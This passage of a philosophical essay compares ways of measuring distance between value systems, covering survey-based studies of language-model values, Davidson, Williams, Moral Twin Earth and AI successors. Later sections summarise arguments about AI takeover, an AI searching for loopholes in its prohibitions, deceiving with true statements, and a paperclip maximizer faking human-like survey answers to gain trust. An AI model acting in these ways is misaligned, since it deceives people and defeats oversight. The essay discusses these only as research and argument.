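Suppose that 80% of people in one country and 40% in another say religion is important. Two people chosen at random disagree 32% of the time in the first country and 48% of the time in the second, so the average, *H*<sub>S</sub>, is 0.40. If the countries are the same size, 60% of the combined population say religion is important and *H*<sub>T</sub> is 0.48. The distance is 0.08/0.48, or about 0.17. A sixth of the variation is between the countries and the rest is within them, even though the share who say religion is important is twice as high in one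 as in the other.

A table of these distances helps psychologists choose participants who are more culturally diverse. In Nautilus' *The Cultural Distances Between Us*, Muthukrishna complained that psychologists often recruit people online from many countries who are only superficially diverse. Muthukrishna and colleagues also report that cultural distance predicts various psychological outcomes. Our diplomat could test her measures in the same way.

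But *F*<sub>ST</sub> isn't a metric, because it breaks the triangle inequality. If nobody in country A agrees with a statement, half the people in country B do, and everybody in country C does, then the distance from A to B is 0.33, and so is the distance from B to C, but the distance from A to C is 1.

Xu and colleagues use a different measure, which compares only each country's most common answer to each question. It runs from 0, for identical answers, to 100, for answers at opposite ends of every scale. Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand are 44 apart on average. On a yes-or-no question, however, this measure puts a country where 51% say yes at the maximum distance from one where 49% do, and at zero distance from one where 99% do. The *F*<sub>ST</sub> distance is 0.0004 between the countries with 51% and 49%, and 0.31 between those with 51% and 99%.

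Xu and colleagues also told language models to answer as members of these five cultures. The average distance between the imitated cultures ranged from 20 to 36 across the models, so every model made the cultures seem more alike than they are.

### Comparing models with one another

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) estimated utility functions for 23 language models from the models' choices rather than from a questionnaire about values. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, switching the order of the options.

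A model sometimes changes its answer, so Mazeika and colleagues represented the utility of each outcome by a bell curve with an average *μ* and a spread *σ*. The chance that the model prefers *x* to *y* is then

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*<sub>*x*</sub> − *μ*<sub>*y*</sub>) / √(*σ*<sub>*x*</sub>² + *σ*<sub>*y*</sub>²))

where Φ turns a number into a probability, with 0 giving 50%. If *x* is one unit better than *y* on average and both have a spread of 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 92% of the time. The researchers looked for the averages and spreads that best matched each model's choices. The match was better for more capable models, which also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring a parrot to a kitten, a kitten to a bicycle and a bicycle to a parrot. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples were circular.

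Mazeika and colleagues compared two models by treating each model's list of 500 utilities as a vector and taking the cosine of the angle between the vectors. If the utilities in each list average zero, this cosine equals the Pearson correlation that EPIC uses. More capable models had more similar utilities, and the researchers suspect this is because the models' training data overlap.

Some of the increase may come from less noisy answers. Suppose two models have preferences that correlate at 0.9, but only half of the variation in each list of estimated utilities reflects those preferences. The lists will correlate at only about 0.45. If two later models have the same preferences as the first two but answer more consistently, they will seem to have converged.

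The comparison also included no people, although for political questions the researchers had a language model imitate politicians. Models could become more alike by moving towards human values or away from them. Two sets of values can also have a high cosine similarity, or a small Pearson distance, and still differ seriously on a few outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from a separate set of choices that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

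### Comparing models with people

*Do LLMs Have Values?*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), places 106 language models and about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents in the same space by converting their answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values. The researchers asked each model 242 questions from the survey in 625 imaginary situations that varied economic pressure, social norms, danger and social rank.

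A model's scores vary from one situation to another, just as a country's scores vary from citizen to citizen. Zhang and colleagues therefore represent each model and each country as a cloud of points and measure the Wasserstein distance between clouds. If each cloud were a heap of sand, this distance would depend on the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other. Their version is the square root of the average squared distance that the grains travel.

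When both clouds follow bell curves, there is an exact formula. For a single value, it is

*W*² = (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂)² + (*σ*₁ − *σ*₂)²

Suppose a country's citizens have an average score of 0.5 for power with a spread of 0.2, and a model has an average of 0.9 with a spread of 0.1. Then *W*² = 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.17, and the distance is about 0.41. The difference in averages accounts for 94% of *W*², and the difference in spread for the rest. With ten values, the first term becomes the squared straight-line distance between the two averages, and the second also depends on how the values vary together.

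The largest distance between any two countries was 0.484. Most models were farther than that from their closest country, and the difference in averages accounted for about 91.9% of the squared distance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training has "crystallized" human values into something unlike the values of any human group.

But a country is an odd thing to compare a model with, because even an average citizen can be far from her own country. Suppose that citizens have a spread of 0.17 on each of the ten values, and that one citizen is exactly average and always gives the same answers. If we treat her as a cloud, her distance from her country is √(10 × 0.17²), or about 0.54, which is more than the largest distance between countries. The whole gap arises because her answers have no spread, whereas for a typical citizen about half of it would come from a shift of the average. The 91.9%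 figure suggests that the models are some way from national averages, but we need to compare them with individuals to know whether that is unusual.

Zhang and colleagues provide a rough way to do this. They sorted the survey's respondents into five types, and their main table lists distances for these types and for a selection of models. The distances in this table aren't Wasserstein distances. They are straight-line distances from the average of all the people surveyed, so they ignore spread, and we can't compare them directly with 0.484. Here are some of them in order:

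| | Distance from the human average |
|---|---|
| Curious Idealists (37.1% of people) | 0.171 |
| Conventional Authority (14.4%) | 0.316 |
| Driven Achievers (13.7%) | 0.322 |
| Hunyuan 7B | 0.410 |
| Quiet Conformists (24.4%) | 0.499 |
| Hunyuan 4B | 0.505 |
| Doubao 1.5 | 0.536 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.608 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.643 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.684 |
| Dynamic Challengers (10.5%) | 0.691 |
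| GPT-5 | 0.974 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.505 |

Six models are closer to the human average than the Dynamic Challengers are, and one is also closer than the Quiet Conformists, who make up almost a quarter of humanity. The figure for each human type is the distance from the human average to the centre of the group, and the group's members are on average at least that far away. So about one person in ten belongs to a group whose typical member is farther from the human average than Claude Opus 4.6. The table's caption places the Dynamic Challengers "outside the natural range of human values space", even though they are a tenth of the people in the survey. Other models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, are much farther from the average than any of the five types, though the table doesn't show how many individual people are also that far away.

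Zhang and colleagues also draw a two-dimensional map on which most models lie outside the human region. They made it with UMAP, which keeps close neighbours together but can distort the distances between separate clusters, so the empty space on the map is weak evidence of a real gap.

There are also doubts about how the ten scales were built. Five language models decided by majority vote which values each survey question measures, and four of the five are also in the table. All five linked a question about the importance of friends to stimulation and conformity. Most readers of Schwartz would first link it to benevolence, the value that concerns people close to us. Different links between questions and values would produce different distances from the same answers, so here too similarity depends on the description.

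### The same pattern in different places

Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, tested whether values fit together in language models as they do in people, rather than how strongly models hold each value. They told seven models to imagine being someone who greatly values power, tradition or another of Schwartz's ten values, and had them fill in his 40-item questionnaire 100 times for each prompt. They then mapped the values, placing those that tended to rise and fall together close to each other.

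They compared this map with the human one by shifting, rotating and resizing it until the two matched as closely as possible (Procrustes analysis). Their similarity score is 1 minus the remaining mismatch. All the models produced Schwartz's circle, and the scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.88, depending on the model and on how the researchers mixed the ten imaginary characters into a population.

This is consistent with the large distances that Zhang and colleagues found. Adding two points to everybody's score for power would leave all the correlations between values unchanged, and so the map too. Two societies could therefore have the same map even if one cared far more about power. It is also unclear whose values the map represents. The prompts used Schwartz's own descriptions, and a model that knows his theory could follow it in any role. Its answers could then show that it knows how values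 relate to each other without showing how strongly it holds any of them.

### Do the questions measure the same thing?

All these comparisons assume that a given answer means the same thing whoever gives it. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. Suppose that a person's answer to a question is

*τ* + *λη* + noise

where *η* is how much she cares about a value, *λ* is how strongly her answer depends on it, and *τ* is the answer she would give if *η* were zero. To compare the averages of two groups, we need *τ* and *λ* to be the same in both. If people in one country care about tradition as much as their neighbours but avoid the top of any scale out of modesty, their *τ* is lower, and a survey will find a difference in values where none exists.

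Even surveys of people have trouble measuring values the same way across countries, a property called invariance. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) describes a long dispute over this problem. Political scientist Christian Welzel, who created a widely used index of how much people value freedom and equality, argues that strict invariance is too much to demand. Others reply that ignoring invariance distorts the results. One analysis found that only the part of Welzel's index about personal choices, such as abortion and divorce, works the same way across countries.

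The evidence that invariance fails between people and language models is stronger. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models tests of personality and attitudes to risk. Many such tests include reversed questions. An anxious person should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool", but someone who agrees with everything will agree with both. On a scale from 1 to 5, a respondent with a true anxiety of 4 should answer 4 and 2. If she tends to answer one point too high, she will answer 5 and 3. Adding half the difference between her answers to the midpoint of 3 still gives the correct 4, and the average of her answers shows her tendency because it is one point above the midpoint.

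Among almost 21,000 people, those who scored higher on the ordinary questions scored lower on the reversed ones, as they should, but models that scored higher on the ordinary questions also scored higher on the reversed ones. Meyer and colleagues calculate that such habits account for 81–90% of the variation between models on the personality test, compared with 9–16% between people. The habits were weaker in the most capable models but did not disappear. Meyer and colleagues didn't test questions about values, and they warn against concluding that models have no stable dispositions. But if these habits also affect answers about values, a model that tends to choose answers near the top of every scale could look far from people even if its values are not unusual.

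Careful scoring can correct for this, but it is easy to get wrong. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) reports that an earlier audit failed to reverse models' answers to 13 reversed questions before comparing them with people's answers, which roughly doubled the gap on those questions. Zhang and colleagues' formula for scoring models is a sum in which some questions count negatively, while their formula for scoring people is an average of scores from 0 to 1. If the two formulas don't match exactly in practice, some of the shift the researchers found comes from the scoring.

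Another way to check a questionnaire is to see whether it predicts behaviour. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) ranked the ten values for eight models in two ways, from the models' answers to Schwartz's questionnaires and from how likely each model was to produce various replies to everyday requests for advice or opinions. Human raters had helped to link these replies to values. The rankings from two versions of the questionnaire had an average correlation of 0.74, but the correlation between the 40-item questionnaire and the everyday replies was only 0.31. People's questionnaire results, however, did help predict which of the same replies they would identify with. Song and colleagues think the models recognise what a questionnaire is about and give the socially desirable answer.

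Defenders of these measurements can rely on rankings instead of exact scores. Didenko and colleagues gave twenty models short scenarios with two reasonable options each, and varied the topic, the model's role, the language and the amount of randomness in its answers. The scores sometimes moved by more than 20% of the scale, but the models stayed in roughly the same order. That would support claims that one model is more traditional than another, but it doesn't rule out habits like those Meyer and colleagues found. The options always appeared in the same order, and the second option was the one that added to a model's score in 129 of the 141 cases where the researchers could tell. A model that tends to pick the second option would therefore score high on every topic and in every role. Didenko and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to repeat part of the test with the order switched. They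 also had no human participants, so their ranking includes only models.

### From a gap to a difference in kind

Even if better questionnaires confirmed that most models are farther from any country than countries are from one another, this would still be a difference in degree. Each of the ten scores is an amount, and models can reach many of the scores between theirs and a person's. Zhang and colleagues raised one small model's score for power from 0.44 to 0.85 by changing the prompt, which is almost as large as the biggest distance between two countries.

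No distance in this space could show that models differ from us in kind, because scoring someone on tradition assumes that they can value it more or less. (Whether they must also share our concept of tradition is a separate question.) A difference in kind would more likely appear as a failure of measurement invariance, where the questions no longer measure anything in one of the groups. But invariance can also fail between two countries, and the test may be at fault. For example, a question about enjoying parties reveals little about the values of a system that can't attend one.

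Zhang and colleagues accept that surveys designed for people may miss values that no human has, and they hope researchers will develop methods based on what happens inside the models. The paperclip maximizer shows how much a survey could miss. If it answered honestly, it would presumably say that friends, pleasure, tradition and security don't matter to it in themselves, so it would score low on nearly everything. The closest of the five human types would probably be the Quiet Conformists, who score low on all ten values. If it wanted people to trust it, it could copy an average person's answers, and its measured distance from that person would then be zero.

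## Shared evaluative concepts: when another outlook can be compared with ours at all

Someone who knows what a tradition is can score low on tradition, but the scale may not apply to someone who lacks the concept. This suggests that two value systems may differ in degree, and so be a certain distance apart, only where they share evaluative concepts, and that elsewhere they may differ in kind. Evaluative concepts are the ones we use to assess things and not only to describe them, such as "good", "cruel" and "fair".

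On this proposal, the paperclip maximizer might be too alien for there to be any distance between its values and ours, even a very large one. But the American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that nothing with a mind could be that alien.

### Davidson's argument from interpretation

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) argued against the idea that people with different "conceptual schemes" see the world in ways that no translation can connect. He observed that the usual metaphor for this idea, different points of view, undermines it. We can plot points of view only on a common system of coordinates, and if we have one, the schemes can't be so hard to compare.

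His argument starts from how we understand anyone at all. Suppose a ketch sails past and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." The two kinds of boat differ in where the smaller mast stands. Either your friend has mistaken one for the other, or he uses "yawl" differently from you. If his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, the second explanation is more likely. You can weigh these explanations only because you assume he agrees with you about nearly everything else, including that there is a boat in front of you.

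With a stranger whose language you don't know, you have to assume much more. You can't interpret her words until you know what she believes, and you can't find out what she believes until you can interpret her words. You can only start by supposing that she is right about most things, by your standards, and matching her sentences to the circumstances in which she accepts them. Davidson calls this charity and thinks we have no choice about it. If we could match none of a creature's noises to anything, we would have no reason to call them speech. He concludes that we could never be in a position to judge that someone's concepts or beliefs were radically different from our own.

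Davidson considers an objection that resembles Hanson's account of drift. Perhaps we could translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians could translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody could translate Plutonian into English. Enough small differences would then add up to a total one. He answers that we would have to know that the Saturnian really was translating, and that if the results made no sense to us, we would start to doubt our grasp of Saturnian. This answer is less convincing when applied to our descendants. Each generation would have grown up talking to the one before, so people in every generation would know from experience that the adjacent generations could think.

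Davidson extended the argument to values in a 1984 lecture. In *Problems of Rationality*, a collection that includes the lecture, Davidson (2004) writes that creatures with thoughts and speech "necessarily share their leading values with us". He holds that the objects of your beliefs and desires also cause them. To find out what you want, I must therefore assume that the things around us make you want roughly what they would make me want. We can still differ, but our differences make sense only against a background of agreement.

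### Interpreting a paperclip maximizer

The obvious difficulty is that we have been describing the maximizer's goal without trouble. We can see whether Davidson's argument allows this by imagining that we meet a maximizer whose language we don't know and applying the method of interpretation from the same lecture.

We begin by finding out which of its sentences it would rather have true, before we know what any of them mean. Davidson borrows a theory of decision from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which an agent is indifferent to news that it was already certain of, such as that it will either snow tomorrow or not. If we count such news as 0, and *p* is how probable the agent thinks a sentence is, then

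*p* × (value of the sentence being true) + (1 − *p*) × (value of its being false) = 0

A sentence worth 1 to the maximizer if true and −99 if false must have a *p* of 0.99. One worth 1 if true but only −0.01 if false has a *p* of about 0.01. In Davidson's own example, he might want equally to learn that there will be no nuclear war tomorrow and that he will find a quarter in the street. He would mind the opposite news much more in the first case because he is almost certain of peace and hardly expects the quarter.

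Next, we look for what changes these probabilities. If the maximizer becomes almost certain of a sentence whenever it rains near its sensors, the sentence probably means that it is raining. We can gradually work out the rest of the language from such clues. When we then translate the sentences that the maximizer most wants to be true, we find that they are about paperclips.

We needed the maximizer to have mostly true beliefs and reasonably consistent preferences, but we did not have to care about paperclips ourselves. Davidson says that theories of this kind restrict only how an agent's preferences fit together, not what the agent prefers, and that once we understand the sentences a person wants to be true, we know what he wants. By his own method, then, shared beliefs seem to be enough.

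A defender of Davidson could point out that the maximizer would share many of our preferences. It would want working sensors, steady electricity, accurate maps and bridges that don't collapse under its trucks. If it seemed to want none of these, we would doubt that we had translated it correctly. Davidson counts any wanting as an evaluation, so these preferences could qualify as shared values. But they concern means, and people are alarmed by the maximizer's ends.

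*Language and the Objectivity of Value* defends a stronger thesis, that all thinking creatures share certain basic values. It extends this to ethical values by adapting an argument from the philosopher Tyler Burge that rational creatures have a concept of agency that lets them take responsibility for some of their attitudes. The maximizer could take responsibility for its beliefs about wire by correcting them when they were wrong, but it is hard to see why this would lead it to care about anyone.

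Davidson raises a different problem for the proposal about overlap. He says that when people think differently from us, no evidence can force us to decide whether the difference lies in their beliefs or in their concepts. Suppose that posthumans have a word that we translate as "cruel". They apply it to waking someone from a dream but not to pulling off someone's arm, since their arms grow back. They may share our concept but have different beliefs about what causes suffering, or they may have a different concept. Asking them whether losing an arm hurts would help only if we had already translated "hurts". If Davidson is right, there is no definite point where shared concepts end and a difference in kind begins.

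### Outlooks that nobody could adopt

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that we could understand an outlook and still be too far from it for praise or blame to have much point. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, he distinguishes real from notional confrontations. A confrontation between two outlooks is real if there are people for whom both are real options. An outlook is a real option for a group if they already have it, or could adopt it in their actual circumstances without losing their grip on reality or deceiving themselves on a large scale. Nobody today can live as a Bronze Age chief or a medieval samurai, so our confrontation with their outlooks is only notional.

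The same is true of phlogiston theory, an abandoned account of combustion, but we can still say that it is false. Williams doubts that ethics is objective in the way science is, and thinks words like "right" and "wrong" are out of place in a notional confrontation between ways of life. He calls this view the relativism of distance. He had defended it in an earlier essay, *The Truth in Relativism*, where he claimed that relativism contains some truth in ethics but made no such claim about other subjects.

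Williams thinks people can react to one another without sharing evaluative concepts. Members of a society without human sacrifice may be horrified by a society that practises it, even though the two groups think of the ritual in different terms. The first group need only see that a captive is being deliberately killed. So a shared description is enough for us to compare outlooks, and even to condemn them.

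Williams at least intends distance to be a matter of degree. He says that we should recognise that others are "at varying distances from us", rather than draw a line between "us" and everyone else as relativists usually do. *The Truth in Relativism* also treats being a real option as a matter of degree. But this distance isn't symmetric, because many people from surviving traditional societies can take up a modern life, while few of us could take up theirs. It can also change while everyone's values stay the same, since new circumstances may make an outlook livable that wasn't before.

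*The Relativism of Blame and Williams' Relativism of Distance* argues that the test gives the wrong answers. Williams holds that all confrontations between living cultures are now real, yet a group of Western liberals could not authentically adopt the outlook of a Yemeni village. They could not adopt Victorian views on women's votes and bare ankles either, but Williams never meant to put the Victorians beyond criticism. The paper also questions whether being unable to convert to an outlook should stop us from judging it. It suggests that only blame lapses. If people could not have known better, given the moral thinking of their time, we can be disappointed in them without blaming them.

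The paperclip maximizer makes the second objection more pressing. No human community could live for paperclips and stay sane, so by Williams's definition our confrontation with the maximizer is notional. But if it were taking the steel out of our hospitals, most people would see a point in calling this bad. Williams himself says the most important thing is whether there is a question to settle about which group's way of life will prevail. Here there would be, even though neither side could convert to the other's way of life.

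The philosopher Carol Rovane has proposed a stricter reading, which the same paper rejects as an account of what Williams meant. On her reading, an outlook is in notional confrontation with ours only if we can't tell whether the two conflict. Her reading is closer to the proposal about overlapping concepts, and some posthumans might qualify. The maximizer would not, because we can easily see that its plans conflict with ours.

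Williams also applied his relativism to the future. He says people in a remote future society are a special case because our confrontation with them is purely notional, yet we can influence what they will value. He thinks we should not try to fix our values in them, but should leave them enough resources for a decent life, our knowledge, and the practice of free inquiry and reflection. Hanson could welcome this advice, but not every successor would carry on the reflection Williams wants to pass on. Strange posthumans would do so if they kept asking how to live, whatever they concluded. The paperclip maximizer would need inquiry to make better factories, but it would have no use for asking whether to make paperclips.

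### Disagreement and replacement

Davidson remarks that when people throw rocks or shoot at each other, there may be no proposition that one side believes and the other denies. If we fought the paperclip maximizer, whether we also disagreed with it would depend on whether both sides were using the same concept. Philosophers have tested their intuitions about this with an imaginary planet.

In the 1970s, Hilary Putnam imagined a twin of Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. When people there say "water", they mean that liquid, so they don't disagree with us about what water is. In the early 1990s, Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons adapted the story to create Moral Twin Earth, where people use "right" and "wrong" much as we do, to praise, to blame and to decide how to act.

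Horgan and Timmons were attacking the theory that a moral word refers to whatever natural property causes us to use it as we do. *Moral Twin Earth* (2011), a blog post on the argument, explains that, on this theory, if we praise actions according to how much happiness they produce, then "right" refers to maximizing happiness. Suppose that people on Moral Twin Earth instead praise actions according to whether they follow certain rules, whatever the consequences. We say that it is right to lie to save a life, and they say that it isn't. According to the theory, both statements are true because they are about different properties, as with the two liquids. But Horgan and Timmons hold that, intuitively, the people on the two planets disagree, and Levy's *Moore on Twin Earth* identifies this intuition as the basis of their case.

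If the intuition is correct, two groups can share a moral concept because it does the same job for both, even if they apply it to different things. *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* reports that many philosophers consider the objection fatal to any theory it applies to. *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) replies that Horgan and Timmons left out too much detail, and that the example loses its intuitive force once the detail is supplied. We can easily picture the inhabitants as foreigners with whom we could argue and perhaps agree. People might feel differently if told that no argument would ever change either side's mind.

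Matti Eklund's *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017) considers communities of this kind without assuming that they share our concepts. Suppose that another community has a word, "ought*", that guides its members' decisions just as "ought" guides ours but applies to different actions. They may be correct about what they ought* to do. If we object that they don't do what they ought, they can answer that we don't do what we ought*. We can't settle this by asking which word people ought to use, because that question already uses one of the two words. One possible solution is to argue that a concept's role in guiding decisions determines what it applies to, so two concepts with the same role could not apply to different actions.

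Suppose a paperclip maximizer calls an action "clippish" when it leads to more paperclips. We can agree that melting down a bridge would be clippish, so we can't point to any mistake the maximizer has made. But the maximizer also uses "clippish" to decide what to do, which is one of the ways we use "ought". If that is enough for a shared concept, we disagree with the maximizer about what ought to be done. We also use "ought" in other ways, such as to explain why someone should feel guilty, and the maximizer may not use "clippish" in any of those ways. So the uses of two evaluative words can overlap to a greater or lesser degree.

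The proposal about overlap gives odd results whether we identify concepts by what they apply to or by their role in guiding decisions. If any difference in application makes two concepts different, then a community that judges 999 actions in a thousand as we do still differs from us in kind. If concepts are the same whenever they guide decisions, then the maximizer shares at least one evaluative concept with us and differs only in how it applies that concept.

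### Knowing a concept and caring about it

A con artist may understand trust better than his victims do. In the same way, an AI might have all our evaluative concepts without being moved by any of them.

There is good evidence that AI models organise many concepts much as people do. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2025) showed models three objects at a time and asked which was the odd one out. They used 4.7 million answers about 1,854 objects to work out which objects the models treated as similar, and described the pattern with 66 dimensions. Many of the dimensions were easy to interpret, and the objects formed clusters like those in human judgments. The study covered concepts of things such as animals and tools, not evaluative concepts, but Yehudai and colleagues found something similar for Schwartz's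 ten values.

Neither result establishes what a model values. A capable paperclip maximizer would also learn to tell tools from animals, and would need to know what people call cruel to predict which of its factories would attract protests. Its concepts could overlap completely with ours. To distinguish the maximizer from us, the proposal must therefore count only the concepts that guide what an agent pursues as an end in itself. That is much harder to measure, as the gap between models' questionnaire answers and their everyday advice showed.

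Knowing a concept may still make it easier to acquire the corresponding motive. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith compares the training of AIs with natural selection. Selection could not have made our ancestors care directly about spreading their genes, because they had no concept of genetic fitness. Language models learn from human writing, so they have concepts of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty before developers start training them to behave well. He thinks this makes those concepts more likely to shape their motives. He adds that researchers often find human-like concepts inside models, but warns that the researchers may mainly be reporting the concepts they can recognise.

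### Alien drives and safe behaviour

Carlsmith was answering Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that training won't produce human-like motives. In a December 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith put their case in four steps:

1. AIs built with anything like current methods will have a complex tangle of strange, alien drives that happened to produce well-rewarded behaviour in training.
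2. What these AIs want most is a world that is basically worthless to humans.
3. Superintelligent AIs of this kind will be able to take over the world and optimize it for what they want.
4. If we build them, they will therefore take over and create a basically worthless world.

He doubts the first step but doesn't dismiss it. He complains that people treat each episode of bizarre AI behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard, without treating good behaviour in new situations as evidence that it is easy. Even so, he finds it plausible that we would discover quite alien motives if we really understood how current models make decisions. Some of the private reasoning that researchers have published reads to him like the work of a strange mind. (Carlsmith wrote the essay shortly before joining Anthropic, which develops AI models, and says that he speaks only for himself.)

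His main reply is that alien motives need not be dangerous. He accepts that letting an AI with slightly wrong long-term goals optimize the universe would be disastrous. But developers can aim for AIs that follow instructions safely, and he thinks this leaves more room for error. The motives that matter most for safety would then concern actions rather than distant outcomes. For example, an AI might refuse to lie now even if it could predict that refusing would lead it to tell five lies later, because it would not be trying to minimize the number of lies in the world. It would also obey an instruction that led to its shutdown, even though it could then obey no more.

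Carlsmith says that these motives need not be built from human concepts, provided that they lead to safe behaviour in the dangerous situations the AI actually faces. He compares such AIs with image classifiers, which can mistake a carefully altered picture of a gorilla for a school bus, as no human would, but may still be reliable enough for ordinary use. On this view, safety depends on where an AI's concepts differ from ours, and a count of all the differences could be misleading. An AI with a very odd idea of honesty might be safe because the oddities never came up, and a nearly human idea of honesty might still fail in the one case that mattered.

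Like Grace's comparison with face generators, this one leaves out the effects of search. An AI with a long-term goal may search for ways around its own prohibitions, a problem Carlsmith discusses. Suppose its concept of lying covers false statements but not true statements chosen to mislead. This small gap between its concept and ours may hardly matter in casual conversation. But if the AI could get much more of what it wanted by deceiving people, it would have a reason to do so with true statements, and the gap would become important.

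Carlsmith agrees that alien motives make it harder to predict what an AI will do in a new situation. He says no one has shown that safe obedience is as fragile as value may be under extreme optimization, so the strangeness of an AI's drives is not enough to prove that it will try to take over. But if AIs are smarter than us and have strange drives, he considers it extremely dangerous to depend on them to turn down chances to seize power. If people have to rely on such AIs at first, he thinks they should try to stop quickly.

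## Capacity for valuable experience as a dividing line

All the comparisons so far would work equally well for agents that feel nothing. An unconscious machine could rank outcomes, apply the word "cruel" as we do and score high on tradition. Many people think these comparisons leave out the most important thing about our successors, which is whether they will have experiences that are good for them.

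This proposal concerns whether an agent is conscious and whether its life goes well, as well as what it values. Here, an agent is conscious if there is something it is like to be that agent. Schwitzgebel (2023) illustrates this in *Borderline consciousness*. If you pinch the back of your hand, the mild pain is a conscious experience, but the adjustments that keep you balanced as you walk are not. Neither being conscious nor getting what you value ensures that your life goes well. A novelist who cares only about her books may see them all succeed and still be miserable, while a dog with no opinion about the future may be very happy.

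*Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* summarises a distinction the AI researcher Paul Christiano drew in 2018 between whether an AI has morally desirable preferences and whether it is a moral patient, a being whose suffering matters. He warned that compassionate people tend to confuse the two questions. If an AI can suffer, we shouldn't mistreat it, but we may still have no reason to be pleased when it gets what it wants. Christiano thinks its preferences matter more for the long-run future.

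### Four successors

We can combine two kinds of values with the presence or absence of consciousness:

| | Wants only paperclips | Wants many things, some of them strange |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious | Feeling maximizer | Feeling posthumans |
| Not conscious | Unfeeling maximizer | Posthumans who have given up feeling |

Unlike the earlier measures, which compare what beings value, this proposal compares whether they can have valuable experiences. It therefore groups us with the maximizer that has feelings and separates us from the posthumans that don't.

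Suppose that posthumans gradually replace their neurons with faster chips, and that chips, unknown to them, can't support consciousness. Their descendants might still write poems about grief and rank every possible future exactly as we do. They might agree that a universe of art and conversation with nobody conscious would be worthless, without realising that they live in one. The distance between their goals and ours would be zero, but a line based on the capacity for valuable experience would separate them from us and put a machine that felt delight at every paperclip on our side. The criterion therefore compares bearers of value, meaning beings for whom things can go well or badly, and is not strictly a measure of distance between value systems.

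Whether the agent in charge can have valuable experiences also doesn't determine which future is better. A paperclip maximizer with feelings might experience its work as scratching an itch that never goes away. If we rate an empty universe at zero, that future is below zero, and an unfeeling maximizer's future is better. Even a contented maximizer might be the only happy mind among galaxies full of paperclips, while an unfeeling machine that cared about people could fill the same galaxies with happy people. To judge a future by its experiences, we have to count everyone's, not just those of the agent in charge.

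### What people ask of a successor

The blogger Scott Alexander describes two futures in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). In the optimistic one, robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy, argue about politics, remember humans fondly and make art we could not understand. In the pessimistic one, an unconscious paperclip maximizer kills everyone and erases all record of us. He expects something in between by default, and considers what would make a successor to humanity acceptable.

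He begins with consciousness and thinks its permanent disappearance might be a total loss. He would also be more willing to accept AIs that were clearly distinct individuals and that cared about art and philosophy. Even a paperclip maximizer would study physics, he says, but human music may be an accident of how our brains are built, and intense optimization for one goal could remove it. He doesn't expect people to preserve these things by merging with AIs, and he compares the idea to chess. For about ten years after a computer beat the world champion, a grandmaster working with a program could beat a program alone, but now the human adds nothing.

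Even if AIs met all these conditions, Alexander would object to their replacing us by force. He would want us to stop an alien fleet coming to kill us and take the Earth's resources, even though the aliens are presumably conscious individuals with hopes and dreams. So his conditions concern how successors treat us as well as what they feel and value. The feeling maximizer meets the first condition and perhaps no other, while the unfeeling posthumans might meet all except the first.

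Christiano proposes a more exact test. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI, one that tries to do what we want. If we rate extinction at 0 and the aligned AI's future at 100, a good successor's future must be worth more than 90.

He thinks some unaligned AIs would pass. One candidate is a civilization that evolved inside a simulation of the Earth, since he doubts that moral value depends on very detailed facts about our history. He asks whether life would be worth less if the simulated planets were 10% smaller. But he rejects the idea that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose. People who feel this way think of AIs as children, but he thinks comparing AIs to corporations is just as accurate. It isn't obvious that an automated PepsiCo spreading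 through the universe would create anything of value. He also worries that developers will be able to make AIs seem sympathetic whether or not the AIs deserve sympathy.

Christiano guessed that unaligned AIs, flourishing on their own terms, would recover 25% of the expected value we lose by failing to align them. He added that more thought might move his estimate to 0% or above 90%. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that low estimates often come from picturing every unaligned AI as a paperclip maximizer.

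### Minds too strange to call conscious

Some minds might be too strange to count as conscious. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, Shanahan (2024) imagines plotting all possible minds on a graph, with human-likeness on one axis and capacity for consciousness on the other. He calls the exercise foolish, but uses it to claim that no mind extremely unlike ours would have any capacity for consciousness. He names the region of the graph this leaves empty the "void of inscrutability".

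Shanahan's argument comes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that words for sensations get their meaning from what people can observe together. People came to regard octopuses as conscious by studying their nervous systems and diving to watch how they explored new objects. With a stranger entity, we would first have to find a way to interact with it. Shanahan describes a featureless white cube discovered on the Moon. Scientists work out that the activity inside it is a computation that simulates a small world and an agent living there. Engineers then place an object of their own in that world and use it to interact with the agent. Only then could people usefully discuss whether the agent is conscious. Shanahan says that if its behaviour remained unintelligible whatever anyone tried, there would be no hidden fact about its experience for us to miss.

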